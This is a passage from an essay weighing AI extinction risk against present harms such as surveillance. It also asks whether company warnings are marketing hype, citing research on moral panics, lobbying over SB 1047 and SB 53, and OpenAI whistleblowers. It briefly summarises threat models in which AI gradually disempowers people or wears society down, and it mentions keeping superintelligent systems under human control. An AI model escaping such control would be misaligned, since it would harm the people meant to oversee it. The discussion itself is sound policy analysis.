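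These results favour Sunstein on extinction, since evidence could in principle settle a forecast. But Koçak and colleagues compared people who disagreed about the same risk, while the third premise is about how different risks compare. Two people could agree that AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone this century and that it already helps employers spy on their staff, yet disagree about which matters more. One might give more weight to the number of lives at stake, and the other to harm that is certain and falls on people with little power. The software also had to infer more than 40 percent of the speakers' value premises, because the speakers left them unstated.

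Some researchers reject the comparison because they think present harms could build up into a catastrophe. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes two such accounts. Atoosa Kasirzadeh expects manipulation, surveillance, insecurity, economic disruption and lost rights to wear down society until it collapses. Jan Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence gradually as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government. If either account is right, limiting surveillance now would also help reduce the larger risk. Jedlička is sceptical because both accounts assume that society would slide towards disaster without much resistance. The backlash against data centres suggests that people may resist well before disaster is close.

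### Do AI companies gain from alarm?

Cohen's moral panics came from newspapers, bishops and politicians who condemned somebody weaker. Luccioni and LaCroix think the chief executives, leading scientists and investors of the AI companies are spreading the panic over AI themselves, about their own products. They call such alarm "sophisticated marketing hype". A product that could end civilisation must be very powerful, so a warning about it also gives investors a reason to value it highly. The same warning can justify spending more on "safer" systems, as well as licences and compliance costs that small competitors cannot afford.

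Warning of extinction would be an unusual way to sell AI. Swoboda and colleagues note that tobacco and energy companies played down the dangers of their products, and that a company that frightens the public invites regulation. They also cite a 2024 complaint to the US financial regulator in which OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company's agreements restricted staff from reporting safety concerns. A company that profited from alarm would have little reason to restrict such reports. Swoboda and colleagues think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction for the growth in generative AI investment, which rose nearly eightfold in 2023 to $25.2 billion.

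Many of the people giving these warnings also have nothing to sell. Hinton said he left Google in 2023 so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which made the fear of losing control widely known, came out in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Academics and civil society groups joined the executives in signing the 2023 statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Luccioni and LaCroix are therefore wrong to treat company leaders as the fear's main source, although company leaders get more coverage than most professors.

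An executive can believe a warning and also notice that it impresses investors, so sincerity doesn't settle whether the companies benefit. Actions a company takes at its own expense are better evidence of belief than its statements, and in 2026 OpenAI paused training and shelved a model over safety concerns. Luccioni and LaCroix could reply that even a pause advertises how powerful the model is. But if warnings, silence and pauses all count as marketing, nothing a company does could count against the claim.

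The claim about regulation is easier to check, and the record is mixed. Several large AI companies lobbied against SB 1047, which would be odd if they wanted strict rules to keep out competitors. Luccioni and LaCroix say only that strict rules may favour the largest companies "depending on how such measures are designed", and California's SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on companies with high revenue, not on their smaller rivals. But the voluntary White House accord let six large companies appear responsible without taking on any legally enforceable duty.

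### Where the two sides could agree

People who rank the risks differently can still agree on which issues are proxies for which hazards, provided they name the hazard first. Recycling a data centre's water does not make the AI inside it easier to control. Keeping a superintelligent system under human control would not stop an employer from using a simpler system to watch its staff. People who fear extinction and people who fear surveillance can accept both statements, because the statements are about cause and effect.

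Whether one AI risk crowds out another is also a factual question. Researchers have found crowding out mainly in attention, and mainly in studies of threats unrelated to AI. The best experiments on AI found no consistent loss of concern about present harms. Attention is most limited in legislatures, where there are examples on each side but nobody has measured the effect. A researcher could measure it from committee calendars by comparing how many hearings dealt with surveillance, labour or bias before and after catastrophe became a regular subject, and checking whether the new hearings replaced those or hearings on subjects other than AI.
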